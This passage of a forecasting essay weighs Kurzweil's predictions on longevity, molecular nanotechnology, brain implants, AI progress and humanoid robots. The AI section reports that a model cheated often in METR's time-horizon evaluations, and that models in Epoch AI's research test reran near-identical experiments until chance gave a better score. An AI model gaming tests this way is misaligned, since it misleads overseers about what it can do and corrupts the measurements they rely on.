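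The goal is only two and a half doublings from the postwar pace. Kurzweil thinks people already get back about four months of life expectancy a year, which would leave little more than one and a half doublings. Reaching the goal by 2032 would be ambitious but not absurd if the pace were growing exponentially, but life expectancy has risen roughly linearly for decades, and the rise has recently slowed.

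If everyone reached longevity escape velocity in 2032, US life expectancy would pass 95 in the late 2040s. The LEAP experts expect it to reach that level around 2100, even with rapid AI progress. But Kurzweil limits his promise to "diligent" people, who might do better than average. This makes the promise harder to check, because national statistics don't count such people separately.

### Olshansky and his critics

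In 2024 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that radical life extension is implausible this century. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the US, Hong Kong and eight countries where people live longest, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly. At current rates, about 5% of girls and 2% of boys would reach 100. Each further gain is also harder to achieve. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require 20.3% fewer deaths at all ages, and raising men's from 82 to 83 would require 9.5% fewer. The formula above assumes that an extra year requires only about 8% fewer deaths, so if anything it understates the difficulty.

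The slowdown in life expectancy gains is real, but part of it has little to do with ageing. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast slower gains for people born between 1939 and 2000, and traced more than half of the slowdown to deaths before the age of five. Rich countries have already prevented most of those deaths, so they can't repeat that gain, whatever happens to medicine for old people.

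Olshansky's critics mostly accept the data and object to the word "implausible". De Grey complained that the paper gives no reason why breakthroughs against ageing shouldn't happen. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* (2024) argues that past trends come from treating the diseases of old age one at a time, while researchers are now trying to treat ageing itself. Progress has also been surprising before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* recounts that many people in the 1960s thought death rates had little further to fall, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought large new gains.

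The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Olshansky's paper allows for treatments that target the causes of ageing. In 2000 he bet against the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks someone alive then will live to 150. Both agreed that this would take a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of this century. They disagree about whether that breakthrough will come, and death rates from 1990 to 2019 can't show whether it will.

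Evidence on the treatments themselves could help show how late longevity medicine is, but so far there is very little of it in people. In worms, silencing a single gene can nearly double the lifespan. The most ambitious approach now in human trials is partial reprogramming. Old and young cells carry much the same genes but regulate them differently, and researchers try to restore the younger pattern without turning the cell back into a stem cell. Newsbomb reports that a human trial began in 2026 on damaged cells of the optic nerve, mainly to test safety, which is still far from treating a whole body. Researchers are also studying two existing drugs, metformin and rapamycin, but nobody has shown that either extends the lives of healthy people.

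Even if a treatment worked, proving it would take a long time. Somebody who avoids a heart attack may die of cancer the next year, so researchers have to count deaths from every cause. The Russian report *Лекарства могут заставить старение отступить* points out that if a company promises twenty extra years, people have to live those years before anyone can confirm it. Escape velocity could therefore begin in 2032, but nobody could demonstrate it until much later.

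Tests of "biological age" are an unreliable shortcut. In a trial of calorie restriction, ageing slowed by 2–3% on one DNA-based measure, but two others showed no significant improvement. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered biological age on six different measures, a more consistent result. Kurzweil's doctor, Terry Grossman, said in Tucker's feature that tests had put Kurzweil's biological age almost two decades below his real age. Nobody knows how many extra years of life, if any, such a result means.

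Olshansky has the stronger argument for now. His critics are right that a trend can't rule out a new kind of treatment, but for a date as early as 2032, that treatment would have to work already. Drugs now take a median of ten years to get from human trials to approval, so at that pace a drug approved in 2032 would have entered trials in about 2022.

### A range for the unaided dates

How late this field is, if advanced AI does not speed up the work, depends on which promise one means. A modest version of the 2020 prediction is that gene-based treatments for common diseases become routine, and the cholesterol edits are the best guide to when that might happen. At average rates, a drug that has passed Phase I has about a 14% chance of approval, but several companies are pursuing similar edits, and the first could reach the market in the mid-2030s. Wide use would take another five to ten years.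 Without help from advanced AI, the early 2040s seems a reasonable estimate, with a range from 2035 to 2055, which makes this part of the forecast about twenty years late.

Escape velocity is much further off. On a fast path, a whole-body treatment for ageing enters human trials by 2030 and is approved by 2040, a stronger one follows around 2050, and death rates start falling at the required pace by about 2055. Nearly everything would have to work the first time, so the chance of reaching escape velocity by 2055 is perhaps 10%. On a more ordinary path, failed candidates add a decade or two. That path also needs a steady supply of new treatments for different causes of ageing, because each treatment would lower death rates only once.

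That puts the median unaided date at around 2100, with no upper end to the range. LEAP's forecast for slow AI progress is the closest thing to an unaided expert forecast, and a life expectancy of 85 in 2100 suggests an even later date. De Grey, at the other extreme, gives a 50% chance by 2036, according to a quotation in *Longevity escape velocity*. The 2100 figure is a judgement and could easily be wrong by decades.

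A large randomised trial in which people taking an anti-ageing drug died less often, from all causes combined, would shorten the estimated delay most. A blood test that reliably predicted survival would also help, because trials could then finish in a few years. A Phase II pass rate well above 28% for drugs with AI-chosen targets would mean that researchers were getting better at picking targets, which matters more than another good Phase I figure. If remaining life expectancy at 60 in the longest-lived countries rose by more than 0.3 years a year for five years running, the trend would have changed.

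Tumours in the reprogramming trials would push the date back, since cells that go too far towards an embryonic state can form them. Repeated Phase III failures of drugs aimed at AI-chosen targets would also push it back, but the failure of rentosertib alone would be weak evidence of a delay because its chance of success is about even.

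## Judging how late molecular nanotechnology is

In Tucker's feature, Kurzweil predicted that nanotechnology would have "widespread and obvious" effects by the mid to late 2020s, and that brain nanobots would arrive by around 2030. The first date has nearly passed.

Under his broad definition of nanotechnology, a lenient grader could mark the prediction correct. Fatty particles roughly 100 nanometres wide carried the mRNA in billions of doses of Covid-19 vaccine, and every smartphone contains chips with far smaller features. But manufacturers make the particles by mixing ingredients that clump together, and chipmakers print their patterns with light, so neither product is built atom by atom. The narrowest wires on a leading chip are still roughly 12 nanometres wide, or about fifty atoms.

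Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected molecular manufacturing to help overcome poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. With three years of the decade left, nobody has built a machine that can do this kind of manufacturing, so the prediction is almost certainly wrong.

### Drexler's proposal

The idea comes mainly from the American engineer Eric Drexler, who published it in a 1981 paper and made it famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In ordinary chemistry, molecules tumble through a liquid and collide at random, and chemists choose ingredients and conditions that favour the collisions they want. Drexler proposed that machines should hold the molecules and control which ones meet, a method called mechanosynthesis. One cycle works roughly like this:

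1. A tool holds a small reactive fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms.
2. A positioning arm brings the fragment to a chosen spot on the object under construction.
3. The arm pushes until a new bond forms.
4. The arm pulls back, sometimes after a twist, and the fragment's bond to the tool breaks.
5. The tool picks up another fragment.

The method works only if the right bond breaks in step 4. If the new bond is weaker, the fragment comes away with the tool.

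Drexler used the term "assembler" for a device that could do this for a wide range of products. A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. Even at a billion atoms per second, it would need 19 million years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon, so in his 1986 book assemblers build copies of themselves. After fifty doublings, about a million billion assemblers could do the same job in half a second.

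Drexler later replaced free-roaming replicators with a desktop "nanofactory", in which conveyors carry the parts and computers control fixed arms. The smaller arms assemble molecules into parts, and the larger ones assemble those parts into products, including more nanofactories. He expected such a factory to be very productive because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often.

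### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, wrote in his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that such robots would never arrive.

Finney (2001), in the mailing-list post *Re*, quotes Smalley's two main objections. Smalley called the first the "fat fingers" problem. Atoms respond to all the other atoms around them, so a machine that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours. That would take several manipulator arms in a space about a nanometre wide, and the arms, which are also made of atoms, would be too thick to fit. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom would bond to the arm carrying it and the machine often couldn't release it in the right place.

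Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces that letter and the three that followed. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes (the machines that build proteins in cells) do precise chemistry without them. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them.

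Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they need water, and that living things can't make silicon crystals or steel. He asked what chemistry a dry assembler would use. Drexler answered that chemical groups fixed near the reaction site could take the place of a solvent, and that the machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

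Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because his design didn't use them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, adds that both finger problems are objections to mechanosynthesis, not to machines copying themselves. Drexler also wrote in 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. But Smalley's doubt about the length of the list would take experiments to settle, and hardly any had been done by 2003.

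### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. Two days after the exchange appeared, a new US law ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006) examined that question and also the wider one of building complex systems with molecular precision.

It found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices. But in complex products, the small risk of error in each part adds up, and simple self-assembly cannot correct the errors. At some level of complexity, almost nothing would come out right. Cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting good parts from bad ones between stages.

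The committee named three requirements for molecular manufacturing: a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. It found no physical law against patterning matter at atomic dimensions, and noted that one protein complex in photosynthesis works outside a watery environment, which weakens Smalley's argument about water. But the tools for building Drexler's machines did not exist, and a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that the achievable error rates, speeds and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding for experiments. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets in space, published 54 years before a rocket reached orbit, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

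The review contains one date. If chipmakers kept halving their smallest features every five years, industry would reach atomic scale in about forty years, or around 2046. Wires have since shrunk from 90 nanometres to about 12, which is three halvings in twenty years instead of four. At that pace, the date moves to about 2060.

### Atoms placed so far

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal needle so close to a surface that a small current flows between them, which lets researchers see single atoms. The needle can also move atoms. IBM scientists spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2016 a team in Delft made a one-kilobyte memory by rearranging thousands of gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. But xenon atoms only rest on the surface, and a solid machine needs strong bonds in three dimensions.

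That is much harder, partly because researchers rarely know the exact shape of their needle's tip. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of work at the University of Nottingham. The Nottingham team once deposited five copper atoms in a row from a needle, but usually a clump of atoms comes off after the first. Other groups have transferred hundreds of single atoms more consistently. The Nottingham team has only tentative evidence of a four-atom cluster that isn't flat. It also met a version of Smalley's problem with neighbouring atoms when it tried hundreds of times to flip a pair of silicon atoms on an undisturbed surface and always affected a neighbouring pair too.

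CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has avoided the problem of the unknown needle by reversing the arrangement. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, scattered tall, rigid molecules over a silicon surface and lowered a flat-topped silicon probe towards them. Each molecule serves both as a needle that images the probe, where the construction takes place, and as the chemical tool. The researchers remove the molecule's protective iodine atom, switch off the voltage and bring the two sides together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until they react. Then they move to a fresh molecule.

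Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the method to place pairs of carbon atoms (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Blue, Morin and colleagues used it to remove silicon atoms as well (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026).

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
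| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

These results answer part of Smalley's challenge, because the reactions happen in a vacuum, without water, and the tool releases the carbon. On bare silicon, though, it often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving carbon behind. The "sticky fingers" problem is therefore real, but its severity depends on the tool and the surface. Blue and colleagues shortened the tool's legs and replaced one of its germanium atoms with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking. The new version removed silicon every time. Reliable reactions now exist, but there are still very few of them.

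The company has patents and a commercial interest in the method, and the silicon team's underlying data are not public. Freitas and Merkle, who defended Drexler's ideas in their 2004 book, co-wrote all three papers.

The largest carbon pattern is an X of 18 atoms, and the largest silicon pattern is an L made by removing about ten atoms. A nanobot would need far more atoms. A solid diamond cube one micrometre wide contains about 180 billion, or 90 billion carbon pairs. At a 93% success rate, the chance of placing even 100 pairs without a mistake is about one in 900. For a 50% chance of a flawless cube, the failure rate would have to be below one in 100 billion. The requirement for a real machine is somewhat less strict because it could tolerate some faults, and Blue and colleagues have already corrected an error by removing a stray silicon atom. But even 163 successes in a row can't rule out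 a failure rate of nearly 2%.

Speed is just as far off. The papers don't report how long a placement takes, but it is probably several minutes, because the researchers make a new image after each deeper approach. Even at one pair per second, a single tool would take 2,800 years to build the cube, compared with about a day at Drexler's million steps a second. All the carbon work took place at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), although the silicon tool also worked at 77 kelvin.

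Others are making related methods faster. In *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), Robert Wolkow and colleagues describe removing hydrogen atoms from silicon to make error-free groups of more than 100 sites. They want to build circuits from such sites. They estimate that fabrication would have to become 100,000 times faster to manufacture complex devices, and report improvements of about a thousandfold. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes an AI system that finds carbon monoxide molecules on copper and moves them into place with much less human work. Both projects build flat patterns, which are far simpler than a machine with moving parts.

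### DNA, proteins and microrobots

Drexler suggested in 2003 that engineers might start with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid and use them to build more capable machines. This route has produced larger and more useful objects than the microscope has. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about two hundred short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape, typically around 100 nanometres wide. In 2018, researchers in Munich made a DNA arm that turns in an applied electric field and can carry a molecule across a small platform. The same year, another team put a clotting enzyme inside folded DNA tubes that opened in the blood vessels of tumours in mice.

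Designed proteins have progressed further. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature, and in 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine based on one. His laboratory has also designed protein axles and rings that fit together like parts of a motor. But they have no engine and turn only because surrounding molecules jostle them. None of these devices can build a wide range of other things.

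The robots researchers have tested in animals are much larger. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich used magnets to steer a drug capsule about a millimetre wide through blood vessels in pigs and through the fluid around a sheep's brain. That December, researchers in Pennsylvania and Michigan presented a light-powered swimming robot with its own computer and temperature sensor. It measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, while the brain's capillaries are often less than 10 micrometres wide.

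Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT came closer to Kurzweil's idea in 2025. They attached wireless electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices from the bloodstream into an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers powered them with light to stimulate nearby neurons. The group made the devices with chipmaking methods, so a brain nanobot may not require molecular manufacturing.

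### What a brain nanobot would still need

Kurzweil's nanobots have a much harder job. Billions of them have to talk to one another and to computers, and make or break connections between neurons. Several requirements are still unmet:

- **Power.** The Pennsylvania and Michigan robot runs on about 75 billionths of a watt. A billion such robots would use 75 watts, almost four times what the brain itself uses, and the heat would injure it. They would also need a source of energy that reaches deep tissue through a human skull.
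- **Communication.** If each of a billion nanobots sent one bit a thousand times a second, the total would be a trillion bits a second. Something would have to collect all that without overheating the brain or mixing up the signals.
- **Passage.** The devices must get through capillaries without blocking them, then cross the tightly sealed vessel walls that protect the brain. Sarkar's immune cells did this by heading for inflammation, which healthy people don't have.
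- **Immune safety.** The liver and spleen remove most foreign particles from blood. A 2016 review of a decade of cancer studies found that typically only 0.7% of injected nanoparticles reached the tumour. Devices that do reach the brain would have to work there for years without causing scars or clots, and doctors would need a way to remove them.
- **Manufacture.** A billion diamond nanobots one micrometre wide would weigh only about 3.5 milligrams, but would take 90 billion billion carbon placements. Chip factories can make small devices in bulk, although not yet with everything a nanobot needs.
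- **Human trials.** Drugs already take about ten years to get through these, and a permanent implant for healthy people would probably face stricter demands.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. A smaller device passes through capillaries more easily, for example, but has less room to collect power or send a signal.

### Electrodes as another route

Surgeons can already connect brains to computers with implanted electrodes. In 2004 a paralysed man received an implant with 96 electrodes and used it to move a cursor. Neuralink first placed its implant in a person in January 2024. The implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. Most of the first patient's threads slipped out of position within weeks, though he could still control a computer after engineers adjusted the software.

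A rise from 96 to 1,024 channels in twenty years is one doubling about every six years. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so reaching one channel per neuron would take another 26 doublings, or more than 150 years at that pace. If the count doubled every two years, it would get there by about 2077. In June 2025 Neuralink planned to exceed 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, which would be much faster, but a company's plan is weak evidence of a trend. Electrode counts can also overstate how much a device records at once. A chip that Columbia University researchers described in 2025 has 65,536 electrodes but records from only 1,024 at a time.

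Nobody knows how many channels a merger would require. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to turn a paralysed man's attempted speech into text with about 97% accuracy. This restored an ability he had lost, whereas Kurzweil expects people to gain millions of times their present computing power. Electrodes are far ahead of nanobots in human testing, but they require surgery and reach only small parts of the brain.

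### How late without help from AI

One rough way to date molecular manufacturing is to estimate the time needed to go from 18 precisely placed atoms to the 180 billion in a micrometre-wide machine. That takes 33 doublings, which would last until about 2059 at one doubling a year, 2092 at one every two years, and 2125 at one every three years. Growth could be much faster once machines helped to build other machines, but it could stop early if error rates don't fall. The two-year pace seems a reasonable middle case if the method works at all.

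| Without help from advanced AI | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance it never happens as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing of large products | 2060 | 2110 | 30% |
| Billions of nanobots linking healthy brains to computers | 2060 | 2100 | 25% |
| Implants with a million channels in healthy people | 2045 | 2065 | 10% |

These medians are judgements and could be wrong by decades. The nanobot date is slightly earlier than the date for molecular manufacturing because chipmaking offers a second way to build nanobots. Even so, nanobots would arrive about seventy years later than Kurzweil originally forecast.

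Molecular nanotechnology might never arrive, even if Smalley was wrong about the physics. Mechanosynthesis might work for a few valuable products, such as quantum chips, but stay too slow for anything else. Designed proteins could meet most medical needs, leaving little reason to pay for diamond machines. Or people might find that implants and ordinary screens give them enough access to AI, and not want a billion devices in their heads.

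## Judging the pace of artificial intelligence and robots

Kurzweil's dates for genetics and nanotechnology have slipped by decades, but his date for human-level AI, 2029, still looks reasonable. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. Robots have advanced much more slowly, and most of the humanoid robots that companies build are used for research and data collection.

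### AI compared with the 2029 milestone

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor requires a computer to pass a Turing test by 2029, but in his conversation with Peter Diamandis he accepted that AI would match every human expert by then. Passing a Turing test is much easier than matching every expert. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, asked people to chat by text with a person and a computer for five minutes and then pick out the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people picked it as the person 73% of the time.

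The rules of the bet are stricter. Three judges each interview every contestant for two hours, and the computer has to convince at least two of them that it is human. That gives a judge far longer to find a weakness, but a computer could still pass by imitating a person with no special expertise.

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can match experts. A month after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in December 2026. The same month, a LessWrong writer called djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a year. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line, whereas nobody can check a business plan or a nursing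 shift that way.

AI is also strong at software. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a METR estimate of at least 16 hours, or two working days, for Claude Mythos Preview, which was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of progress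 at Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling every four months. A forecaster who extrapolates this trend can therefore move the date that far by choosing how to count cheating. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published account (METR, 2026).

Models do worse on ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published that October, reported that the best models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest leading models, met the standard for an employee.

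Another test, AA-Briefcase, consists of multi-week projects whose details are scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. In June 2026 the best model met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked whole files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, and a busy manager might not notice those mistakes.

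A score of 3% may understate how close AI is to human level. Suppose a task has twenty requirements and a model meets each one 84% of the time, independently. It completes the whole task 0.84²⁰ ≈ 3% of the time. If it improves to 97% per requirement, it completes the task 54% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but scores on all-or-nothing tests can stay low for years and then rise quickly. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements, so many failures weren't near misses.

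AI's ability also varies across fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, supposedly AI's strongest field. If AI has to match every expert, it should be judged by its weakest field.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

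Whether AI reaches that standard by 2029 depends partly on how much it helps to build its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track this. The company uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

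Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, but Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that none of it had reached AL5. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other work records and used its own models to do the rating, so Claude was partly rating its own work.

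The share of the work that Claude does also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. A bigger speed-up has to come from the tasks on which people and AI work together.

METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress directly in the study that Lifland and colleagues used for their November forecast. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae.

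METR also listed reasons to doubt its result. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but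 found it "hard to say exactly how much".

A large gain in one kind of work can produce a much smaller gain in the final result. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree. Under one standard economic formula, if code accounts for a third of research output, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If researchers and computing power each account for half of progress, doubling the researchers' output alone makes progress only √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast.

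In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of changes. Staff delegated 11.9% of code changes entirely to AI agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. The company's internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

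Those two rates differ by a factor of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. With only about six months of data, DeepMind could easily have missed a real acceleration of that size, so its result is weaker evidence against a speed-up than the headline suggests. The company attributed the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, though, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster pace of Gemini releases to AI's help in building new models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He may have been right about the newest models, one of which came out that month, but a remark to a newspaper is much weaker evidence than even a noisy index.

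Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project on its own. As the benchmark, it used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper describing it each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and instructions to invent something better than an older method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

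Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, although their notes described this as misleading. Owen and Bye (2026) point out in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that a person would have to check everything such a system produced, which would reduce the time it saved. Newer models still didn't match the original paper's result, even though the paper was probably in their training data. The test covers only one technique, whose human inventors may have had many failed ideas first, so it can't show how far AI is from matching an average researcher.

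A July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues had a similar outcome. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who originally studied those questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues, much as Naam does, that the usual benchmarks miss this weakness.

These findings are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not by working alone. A company can double its pace if AI writes the code and runs the experiments, even if people still choose which ideas to try. Human-level AI, meaning AI that matches every expert, also has to choose those ideas well. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in the autumn of 2026 that full self-improvement would begin within three to twelve months. They see internal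 models first, but the Epoch AI test gives some reason to expect full self-improvement to take longer.

If nobody deliberately slows development, a reasonable estimate is that AI has a 20% chance of matching top experts in nearly all cognitive work by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by about 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045. This estimate is a judgement, later than the AI Futures Project's forecasts and much earlier than the LEAP panel's. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is within a year or so of the median, which is unusually close for a date he chose more than two decades ago.

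### Humanoid robots

Companies made more than 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024, but real-world use grew by only 10%. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* found that most of the production was in China. Counts differ, partly because not every robot made reaches a customer. Robots in Life's *Market Intelligence*, a compilation of other firms' research, reports that 13,000 were shipped that year.

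A forecast in RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (April 2025) put shipments at just over 40,000 in 2032, worth $2 billion, out of a possible 25 million a year. Production reached half the 2032 forecast within months. Reaching 25 million would take only about ten more doublings, and factories that had just increased output tenfold could plausibly do this within a decade. The forecast's main argument, that few businesses would find humanoids useful soon, has proved more accurate than its numbers.

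Reliability is one reason. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of them correctly. At 72 parts an hour, a 1% error rate means a mistake about every 83 minutes, and each mistake might stop the line until somebody fixes it. Figure said the robot's forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, failed most often. The job was also easy by human standards, because the parts were rigid and always arrived in the same place.

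Homes are much less predictable. When the company 1X announced a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators take over chores the robot couldn't do. Each of those chores produces a recording that can train the next version, and such recordings are scarce. The internet supplied language models with enormous quantities of text, but it has no comparable record of how much force a hand uses to turn a key. Simulations work well for teaching robots to walk but less well for teaching them to use their hands, because friction and soft objects are hard to simulate accurately.

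Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That November, the startup Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recordings of robots handling objects, or about 31 years. Closing the gap would take nearly twelve doublings of the robot data, or until about 2037 if it doubled every year. This date is only a rough guide, because an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of handling objects and robots can use some knowledge from language and video models. But it suggests that a lack of data could hold robots back for years after AI has mastered office work.

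Price may be less of a problem. The April 2025 forecast implies about $50,000 per robot. Robots in Life attributes to Goldman Sachs an estimate that the cost of parts fell 40% in a year, and to Bank of America one that actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints, make up 40–50% of it. But a buyer cares about the cost of finished work:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (price ÷ hours of service + supervisor's wage ÷ robots supervised) ÷ speed relative to a person

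The following examples assume 12,000 hours of service, a supervisor who earns $30 an hour, and no repairs or electricity.

| Robot | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| $50,000, half human speed, four per supervisor | $23 |
| Same, at half the price | $19 |
| Same as the first, but at full human speed | $12 |
| Same as the first, but twenty per supervisor | $11 |

Halving the price of a humanoid robot saves much less than doubling its speed or making it reliable enough to need little supervision. This helps explain why the number doing useful work hasn't risen much as prices have fallen.

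### Driverless cars as a precedent

Google began its driverless car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. That is about a quarter of one percent of Uber's trips, which numbered more than 30 million a day worldwide in 2025.

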